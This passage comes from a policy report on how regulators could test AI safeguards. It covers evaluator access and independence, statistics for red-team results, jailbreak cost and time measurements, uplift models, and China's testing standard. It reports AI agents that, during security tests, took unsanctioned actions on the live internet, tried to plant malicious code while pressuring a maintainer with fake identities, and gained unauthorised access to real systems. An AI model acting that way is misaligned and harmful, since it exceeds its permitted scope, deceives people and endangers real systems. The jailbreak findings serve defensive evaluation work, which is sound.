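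|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model | Two to three weeks | After company review; freely if they test the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Model with filters off | Three to five weeks | Company wrote the reports |
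| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | | | |

OpenAI's three weeks come to 15 business days at most, fewer than the 20 in the Code's example. But OpenAI's testers did the most relevant work, because several of them attacked safeguards directly. These included AISI, the US government's testing centre CAISI, the research group FAR.AI and the participants in an open contest on the Gray Swan Arena platform. The nine also included a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so having many outside testers doesn't guarantee that they are all independent.

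xAI reported both deep access and the longest period, but it didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't judge their skill or independence. The work listed for Anthropic's two testers concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This is a separate matter from whether users can get past a filter. A rule that asked only whether "external testing" had taken place would treat all of these as equivalent.

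By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a diverse range of outside testers. The institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

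Anthropic has since gone further and, in October 2026, began to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

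### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Some outside evaluators only read documents. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They did this in October, before the new access terms applied to their work, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

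The reviewers could judge whether the argument was convincing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In safety-case terms, they agreed because of the models' inability, a reason that will no longer hold once the models improve. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

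The reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment on the evidence in the report, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Reviewing documents can't resolve these doubts. In the invented case, reviewers of the provider's documents might find that the red team had worked for too few hours, or that nobody had tested the account monitoring, but they could not discover a new bypass.

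METR has had access to more information on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

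Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied that review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and a testing rule should include the same right. Reports on safeguard tests will need even more redaction, since a published bypass helps attackers. The public version could give the hours spent, the testers' skill and the result, but the regulator should receive the full report.

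A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

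METR's record partly addresses the worry about social ties. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the conclusion about automated research in an earlier Anthropic report was not adequately supported. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave up its veto but no law requires it to keep giving METR access. A law could fix that by giving the evaluator a right of access that the provider can't withdraw after a bad result.

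### Stopping a provider from choosing a lenient tester

A provider that chooses and pays its own tester has a reason to pick the least demanding one. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests several ways to prevent it in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments published in June. The framework would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the most capable models and publish a review.

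Under a licensing system, evaluators would have to meet published standards and certify their independence, possibly by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. This would keep out unqualified testers, but a provider could still look for the most lenient licensed firm.

Government agencies could also rate evaluators. Anthropic gives the rigour of evaluators' public reasoning as an example of a criterion. This suits document reviews better than safeguard tests, where much of the reasoning has to stay secret. An agency could instead rate testers by the share of planted weaknesses they find, which is harder to fake than a well-written report.

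Random assignment would be the most direct way to stop providers from shopping for lenient testers. If two of six licensed firms are lenient, a provider that picks its own tester can always choose a lenient one, but a random draw would assign it one only a third of the time. If the rule required three different firms, at least one would always be strict. However, a random draw may send a cyber specialist to test a biology filter, so the agency would need a separate list for each kind of risk, and there may not be enough firms to fill them.

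Under pooled funding, developers would contribute to a common fund that pays evaluators, so an evaluator who failed one of them would not lose a client. If the industry controlled the fund's budget, though, evaluators would still have a reason to please the industry as a whole, so the government should set the contributions. Anthropic also mentions cooling-off periods, which would make evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer.

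Anthropic has a commercial interest in these proposals as well as in mandatory testing, since a licensing system might favour evaluators it already works with. Random assignment and pooled funding, however, would take away its freedom to choose its own evaluators. The framework firmly recommends a duty to engage an evaluator, but it says only that governments "could" introduce ratings, random assignment and pooled funding, and that licensing is something to explore. A legislature that adopted only the firm recommendation would still allow evaluator shopping.

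The framework also would not require the evaluator to attack any safeguards, only to examine the models and "gather information about safeguards". A drafter who borrowed this text would need to add that the evaluator must try to defeat the safeguards.

### Keeping the test contained

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards can cause harm themselves. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in which an AI agent had to break into a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and the companies' cyber filters off to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

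In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent. AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

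AISI blamed several features of its own test. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. The instructions did not forbid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without overstepping its limits, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards doing so. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

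That suspicion matters for safeguard tests because an AI tester has a nearly impossible task if the provider's safeguards are good. In the invented case, such a tester might give up on the filters and try to trick one of the provider's employees. An AI attacker with a web browser has many more ways to act in the world than a chat model whose biology filters are being tested.

Hired firms have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by a single outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, after a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts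 had missed the relevant set.

A rule on testing should make containment a condition of access. It should start from AISI's own changes by requiring testers to justify any internet access, monitor each run in real time with the ability to block actions, and check beforehand that the task has a legitimate solution. That last check is difficult in a safeguard test because nobody knows in advance whether a bypass exists. The instructions should therefore say that reporting failure is acceptable, and should list the people and systems that are off limits.

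Testers should also keep complete records of their own. Anthropic found the January incident because it still had the transcripts. Both the Code and the Commission's rules can, for good reasons, limit what the provider records during a test, but without a log, nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. The testers could hold the log under the regulator's control, so that the provider sees it only after the test or an incident.

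### Three teams for the invented case

In the invented case, three separate teams of four people attack the safeguards for 20 business days, not counting preparation and write-up. With eight-hour days, each team has 4 × 20 × 8 = 640 person-hours, 3.2 times the 200 hours available to the attacker in the claim. Each team also knows how the safeguards work, including what the filters look for and what triggers a suspension, while that attacker has only public information.

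The teams should not share notes until they finish. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a particular bypass, and those chances are independent, three teams would all miss it one time in eight. Twelve people in a single team might all follow the first promising idea and miss everything else. Three teams from one firm may also think alike, so it would be better to choose them from different organisations, such as the provider, a hired firm and a government institute. This would also make it harder for any one organisation to suppress a result.

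The test would take 1,920 person-hours. At an assumed €150 an hour, the labour would cost €288,000, excluding computing, secure premises and the biologists who grade the answers. A large provider could easily afford that for a major release, but probably not for every small update. A start-up might struggle to afford it at all, but the Code allows smaller companies to ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

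Although the testing totals 640 hours, each tester works for only 160 hours over four weeks, while the attacker in the claim has 200 hours, or five working weeks. Account monitoring depends on behaviour over time, so extra people can try more ideas but can't reproduce a fifth week of one person's use of an account. The drafter could fix this fairly cheaply by having one member of each team spend a fifth week testing only the monitoring.

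## Deciding what result is good enough

Suppose none of the three teams in the invented case finds a full bypass in their four weeks. The regulator has to decide whether this supports the claim about a non-expert with 200 hours. That depends on what the teams measured and on how much the failure of only three teams can prove.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it captures | How a provider could improve the number without improving the safeguard |
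|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often attacks work | Add weak attacks, which lower the average |
| Hours or cost to the first bypass | How much effort the safeguard demands | Hire slow or inexperienced testers |
| Breadth of a bypass | How many forbidden tasks one method opens up | Define a "full" bypass as slightly broader than the best one found |
| Chance of detection before harm | Whether monitoring stops an attacker in time | Use careless testers, or count alerts that nobody acts on |
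| Remaining help | How useful the model still is to someone who has got past the safeguards | Score the answers on tasks that the bypass happens to spoil |

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to distort. If 10 out of 100 attacks work, adding 900 weak attacks that fail cuts the rate from 10% to 1%. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) points out that even an undistorted rate doesn't show how often failures will happen in normal use, because testers choose attacks to find failures. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same attacks.

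The cost of a bypass is harder to manipulate if a program does the attacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit, built by FAR.AI, that automatically recombines known techniques. FAR.AI used it to run several hundred thousand prompts against four models, then calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal bypass. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A provider could still train its model against the toolkit's techniques, so FAR.AI had good reason to withhold some attacks.

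FAR.AI counts a bypass as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In the invented case, a method would have to work on at least 38 of the 50 tasks. Suppose the regulator instead requires 45 tasks for a full bypass. A method that worked on 44 would be nearly as dangerous, so the testers should also report the most tasks that any single method worked on and the number of tasks that at least one method worked on.

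If nobody agrees beforehand on what counts as a successful jailbreak, the provider and the attacker will argue about it afterwards. Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later listed the harms that its cybersecurity filters are and are not meant to block, and drafted a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. For Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A severity rating is more informative than a yes or no, but this finding doesn't show how many less severe bypasses exist. A provider that both writes the scale and applies it could also make "critical" very hard to reach.

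Detection figures can look better than they are when an attacker makes several requests. In OpenAI's tests with challenging examples, the filters on its GPT-5.6 models flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. If each cybersecurity request had an independent 80.6% chance of being flagged, an attacker who made five would get them all past the filter only about 0.03% of the time. But a trick that hides one request will probably hide the other four too, so the true figure could be much closer to the 19% for a single request.

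Bans are hard to measure in the same test because a team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for bypasses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling red-teamers when they would have been banned, and adding time to their score. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

To measure how much help an attacker could still get, OpenAI ran its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% with the jailbreak and blocking switched off, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the jailbreak and all safeguards on, the model initially solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to 0%, but only for an attack its engineers had already studied.

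### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on most of these measures, so a pass rule also has to limit wrongful refusals. OpenAI's figures for biology show how the two can move together or apart:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
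| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals fell from 30.4% to 1.1%, while unsafe answers to severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. With Astra, OpenAI nearly eliminated the unsafe answers, but wrongful refusals rose by about one per hundred harmless requests. Better training can therefore ease the trade-off, and a regulator needn't treat either kind of failure as inevitable. These scores cover only the model, and the filters outside it may wrongly block more requests.

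Samwald and colleagues treat it as technical progress when a provider reduces biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. To check whether those abilities remain in the invented case, biologists should write harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects, such as a nurse's question about how a toxin causes paralysis. A provider that wrote the questions itself could choose easy ones on unrelated subjects, such as gardening.

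### What a clean result from three teams proves

Suppose that every attempt to defeat a safeguard has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. If that chance is 1%, 300 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 failures in a row give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the chance of success per attempt. A safeguard could therefore pass such a test and still fail against 63% of the people who make 100 attempts.

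The same reasoning applies to whole teams. Let *q* be the chance that a team like those in the test finds a full bypass in 20 days. Each team fails with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent teams all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With the labour cost of €96,000 per team from the invented case, the formula gives:

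| Teams, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on *q* | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | €288,000 |
| 10 | 26% | €960,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | €2.88 million |
| 59 | Just under 5% | €5.66 million |

The bound for three teams equals the earlier 63% because 300 attempts are three batches of 100.

Three failures can't rule out a safeguard that more than half of such teams would beat, but the 63% bound doesn't mean that the next team will probably succeed. Someone who began by treating every value of *q* as equally likely would put that team's chance at 20% after the three failures.

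The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that they are a random sample of similar teams, that the safeguard stays the same, and that every success is noticed. The invented case doesn't fully meet these conditions. The regulator deliberately chose three teams from different kinds of organisation, so it is unclear which other teams count as "similar".

The teams are also much stronger than the non-expert attacker in the claim, so one non-expert's chance of success should be well below *q*, the chance that a team succeeds. But there may be many non-experts, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with their number. Even if *q* were only 9.5%, the upper bound from thirty tests with no successes, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20 similar teams would succeed.

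Paying for thirty teams would be a poor use of €2.88 million, because the formula depends only on the number of teams, not their skill. Three teams that found most of the planted weaknesses would be more convincing than ten that found few.

### Why the attempts are not independent

An attacker who tries 300 prompts may be trying only ten ideas, each in thirty wordings. If all the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% per attempt to 26% per idea. Attackers also improve as they learn, so early failures are weak evidence of how they will do in the third week.

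Palia and colleagues treat red-team results as "evidence about the tested search process", not as a complete account of what an attacker could get. A report should give more than a count such as "no success in 6,000 attempts". It should also describe which approaches the team tried, how long it spent on each, what it could see, and why it gave up.

Two searches for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had very different results. FAR.AI's toolkit found none. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal bypasses for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI could see the exact wording of the filter policy, the filters' decisions in real time and the monitoring model's written reasoning, none of which a real attacker would have. FAR.AI may also have faced stronger safeguards, because OpenAI worked to fix the reported bypasses before launch,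 though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A regulator with only FAR.AI's result would be far more confident in the product than one with only AISI's.

### Mistakes by the judge

Evaluators usually use an AI model as the judge when they have thousands of answers to score. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful would report 60 false successes in 6,000 attempts. If the judge instead misses half of the real successes, finding none in 300 attempts puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 2%, rather than the 1% a judge that caught every success would give.

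In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), automated attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests. Three AI judges then re-scored every apparent success by majority vote. This removes many false alarms, but it can't catch successes that the original scoring missed.

A panel that scored everything would miss fewer real successes. If each of three judges missed 20% of them, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would miss 10.4%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because AI models often make similar mistakes.

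A regulator should therefore have experts re-mark a random sample of the apparent failures. Because the sample is random, the formula for independent attempts applies. If biologists re-mark 300 of the 6,000 answers and find no missed successes, the upper bound on the share of missed successes is about 1%, so the full set could still contain roughly 60. AISI has published a statistical framework for checking how reliable AI judges are.

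### How long experts need to bypass commercial models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known bypass of the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse. Bypassing the later model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new method. The institute has found a universal bypass for every system it has tested.

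| Period | Model | Forbidden requests | Expert effort to find a universal bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Unnamed | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| 2025 | Unnamed | Biological | About 5 hours |
| 2025 | The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

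The comparison of two subjects on one model comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute. The comparison shows why a provider shouldn't be able to cite its biology result as evidence for the whole product. The 6-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times but that AISI could not verify the final fix. The figure may therefore not apply to the product that users got.

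None of these figures is close to the 200 hours in the invented claim. If a rule required a safeguard to resist the UK AI Security Institute's experts for that long, every model in the table would fail. The claim concerns a non-expert, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. But there is no established rate for converting expert hours into novice hours, and once somebody publishes the method, a novice can use it without having to develop one.

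The figures measure how long it takes to make a model comply. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Regulators care about harm, and a number of hours doesn't directly show how much harm to expect. The AI Security Institute co-wrote the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues partly to connect the two, so that developers could set thresholds on what red teams measure. The authors call the central calculation an "uplift model". It starts with the expected damage per year:

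*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, *D* is the damage from one success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Experts estimate *p*(*t*) without the AI model and with an unprotected version of it.

The red team supplies *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, the requests alone take *r*/*Q* days. The safeguards delay the attacker, who reaches the same chance of success later:

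*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model at all.

In a simplified example, ten people a year try to build a weapon, and each needs 100 answers from the model. At five answers a day, this takes 20 days. Anyone who gets all the answers has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. If half of the ten people would persist for 20 days, the unprotected model leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 successes a year.

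Adding safeguards that take 200 hours, or 25 working days, to get past lengthens the attempt to 45 days. The expected number of successes falls to 0.05 a year if only one person in ten would persist that long, but only to 0.15 if three in ten would. Subtracting the 0.01 that would happen without any AI leaves an uplift of 0.04 or 0.14. The red team measured 200 hours in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how many people would persist.

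Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but they think developers can make all of them cautious enough. One of the weakest is that attempts are independent. If somebody posts a bypass online, the 25 days shrink to perhaps an hour for everyone, and the expected number of successes returns to about 0.25 a year. The model also uses a fixed number of attempts per year, but news of an easy method might attract more people.

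Two other assumptions concern how attackers use the model. One is that they make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers would probably drop the requests that the filters block and look for that information elsewhere. The other is that they gain nothing from making more requests each day than planned, which is doubtful when an AI agent can make thousands. The remaining two assumptions are that success takes at least two weeks of effort and that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. More capable models could make the two-week minimum obsolete, and fear of being reported to the police might deter people even if an attempt took no longer.

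Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal bypass appears and the safeguards stop working completely. In their example, risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. Both periods depend on inputs chosen for illustration. The argument would fail for a harm that someone could cause within days, or with only a few answers from the model.

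They call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right for a regulator too, as long as the provider shows how the answer changes with different guesses. Choosing the most pessimistic value every time would be a mistake, because repeated false alarms would burden companies and teach people to ignore the results.

### The safety margin in the Code

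Measure 4.1 of the Code requires providers to allow for this kind of uncertainty. For biological weapons and the other risks that every signatory has to consider, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. These tiers help show when a model needs safeguards, but not how long the safeguards should withstand an attacker. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional.

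The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin suited to that risk. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to account for possible changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. It must also account for weaknesses in the assessment, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards.

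The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the safety margin. Suppose that, in the invented case, the provider's risk estimate is acceptable only if a bypass takes at least 200 hours. Its red teams estimated 300 hours for a previous model, but users found a bypass after 150. Because that estimate was double the actual time, the provider should require an estimate of at least 400 hours this time. If it also expects better attack tools to halve the time needed within a year, it should require 800.

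Each team worked for 640 person-hours, so the result is sufficient with the first adjustment but insufficient with both. The provider chooses the adjustments, so it could leave out the second to pass. But it must detail its margin in the Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The AI Office could therefore ask why a provider with a record of overestimating its safeguards chose a small margin.

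### Three rules for passing

A fixed threshold, such as no full bypass by three teams in 20 days, is the easiest rule to enforce. The provider knows the target in advance, and a regulator with few experts can check the result. FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard based on defences that other developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI products. But FAR.AI warns that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure.

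Providers can also pass a fixed threshold by luck, especially if they can repeat the test and report only a success. Suppose each of the three teams has a 50% chance of finding a bypass. A provider that ran the test up to five times, with new teams each time and no changes to its safeguards, would have a 49% chance of getting a result in which no team found a bypass. The rule should therefore require the provider to register every test before it starts and report all of them.

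Another rule would compare the new model with one that the regulator has already accepted, much as the Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. If the same team attacks both models, the comparison depends less on that team's particular strengths. Small tests still provide little evidence of which model is stronger. If three teams attack each model and only one attack succeeds, that success would be against the old model half the time even if the two models were equally strong.

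Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also let standards fall over time. If each new model's safeguards are allowed to be 5% weaker than the last, the tenth could have only about 60% of the original strength, so the regulator should keep comparing with the original. It should also ask for both models to be tested with new attacks. Astra's gains over its predecessor on the jailbreak tests that OpenAI reported are good evidence of improvement, but they don't show whether refusing 91.5% of requests is enough. A more capable model may need stronger safeguards than its predecessor.

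Under the third rule, the provider submits a reasoned argument, such as a safety case, and the regulator decides whether it is convincing. The argument can combine evidence that no single threshold covers, including hours of attack, monitoring results and the uplift model. This approach depends on the regulator having people who can find the weak step in a long document written by a company with more staff and more information. Palia and colleagues argue that no universal passing score exists. They want the decision-maker to state the claim, the attacker, the test budget, the acceptable uncertainty and the kinds of attack that nobody tested. They also want reviewers to be able to conclude that there is "insufficient evidence", which would stop a provider from treating an inconclusive test as a pass.

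However much of the method the rule prescribes, it is probably safest to use a threshold to reject products and an argument to approve them. Any full bypass within the claimed attacker's reach would mean failure, regardless of the argument. If testing found no such bypass, the provider would still have to argue for approval. Comparisons could cover minor updates between full tests. In the invented case, the three teams found no full bypass, but the provider has evidence of only 640 hours of resistance and needs 800. The regulator could ask for a longer test, or it could accept a smaller margin, in which case it should record who made that decision and why.

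## Prescribing the method or requiring the result

A prescriptive rule could require the provider in the invented case to hire three teams for 20 business days. An outcome-based rule could require safeguards that the attacker in the claim cannot fully bypass, and leave the provider to work out how to show this. A process-based rule could require the provider to write a testing plan and follow it. Most real rules mix the three, so a drafter mainly has to decide how much of each to use.

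### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. Prescriptive rules govern what the company does, such as which equipment it installs. Outcome-based rules govern the results, such as how much pollution it emits. Process-based rules, which the paper calls management-based, govern the planning stage. They require the company to identify its hazards and decide how to control them, and usually to keep records.

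Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescriptive rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable, because one good method will then serve nearly everyone for years. Outcome-based rules need a government that can measure the outcome, or a close proxy, at a reasonable cost. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Where such measurement is possible, they expect outcome-based rules to be generally cheaper than prescriptive ones, because each company can look for the cheapest way to comply.

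They think process-based rules make the most sense where companies differ and the government can't easily measure the outcome. One of their examples is American meat inspection. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit at each critical point, monitor it and correct any failures. The plant chooses the limits and methods, but inspectors can read its records and take their own samples.

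AI safeguards resemble the meat plants more than the power station. Some providers host their models while others publish them, and the technology changes within months. The most important outcome to track is somebody building a weapon with a model's help, but this is too rare to measure, and the harm is too serious for a regulator to wait until it happens. Red-team results are the best available proxy, but three tests that fail to break a safeguard still leave a lot of uncertainty about the safeguard, and even more about the harm. These conditions favor a process-based rule, though a regulator can still use red-team results as a check, as food inspectors do when they take samples.

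A process-based rule also has to make it worthwhile for a company to carry out its plan. Coglianese and Lazer model this with *M*, the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, and *P*₂, the expected penalty for not doing so. The company goes ahead if *M* > −*P*₂. In the invented case, the three-team test costs €288,000 in labour. If the provider gains nothing from it, *M* is −€288,000. With a fine of €1 million and a 10% chance of having to pay it, *P*₂ is €100,000, so skipping the test is cheaper. The chance of paying would have to exceed 28.8% for testing to be cheaper. A real provider would also weigh the benefit of testing to its reputation against the cost of a delayed launch.

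### Principles now and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named evaluation protocol. A requirement can be more specific when experts understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it. Specific rules are also more useful when companies need legal certainty or when their interests differ from the public's.

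They recommend different levels of detail for different duties. Reporting duties should be quite specific, because governments know fairly well what information they need. Requirements for model evaluation and red-teaming should stay "rather abstract for now", in standards as well as in legislation and regulation, because there were no best practices and companies know better than governments which techniques work on their own models. A law could still name red-teaming, list the abilities to examine, involve independent third parties and require companies to use the results when deciding whether to deploy a model.

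Schuett and colleagues still want regulators and third parties to oversee companies closely, and they want governments to build expertise urgently so that rules can become more specific. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's law takes a similar approach. It lets companies design their own risk management but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform later policy.

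The case for abstract testing rules is weaker now than when Schuett and colleagues wrote in July 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute has since published a template for evaluating safeguards and measured how long its experts take to bypass them. Companies' knowledge of their own models also justifies deferring to them more on capability tests than on safeguard tests, because outsiders such as the institute's experts have proved very good at breaking safeguards. A regulator that can call on such testers doesn't need to let the provider choose the attacks.

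### China's question banks

China has a national standard that prescribes testing in detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, various kinds of discrimination, and disclosure of trade secrets. The list does not name biological weapons, though help with one would probably count as endangering national security.

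An appendix, which the standard labels "for reference", describes how to test a model. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types and updates it at least monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and software checks at least 1,000. The provider also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. People test at least 300 questions from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

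A provider can run this test itself and know in advance whether it will pass. The limit on wrongful refusals is also useful, and the European Code has no comparable figure. The test also takes little labor. At a minute per answer, people could check the required 1,600 answers in about 27 hours, compared with 1,920 hours for the three teams in the invented case. Building the question banks would take longer.

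But a model can meet the pass rates and still give one kind of forbidden help to anyone who asks. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 questions on each of 17 types of risk. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions on one type and refuses the other 480 in the bank. Its overall refusal rate is 96%, and it would pass a test on 300 random questions about 95% of the time.

The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible training, but they do not have to keep those questions out of the final test, so a model could pass because it had learned them. The standard also does not require anyone to play an attacker. Companies must monitor what users type for adversarial attacks, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs. The test is static, and the monthly updates keep its questions current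 but do not make it adaptive.

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued this as a recommended standard, although it is also meant to support official registration and testing of AI services. Precise rules still need enforcement, and according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards while they are rushing to develop new models.

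### Volkswagen and the known test

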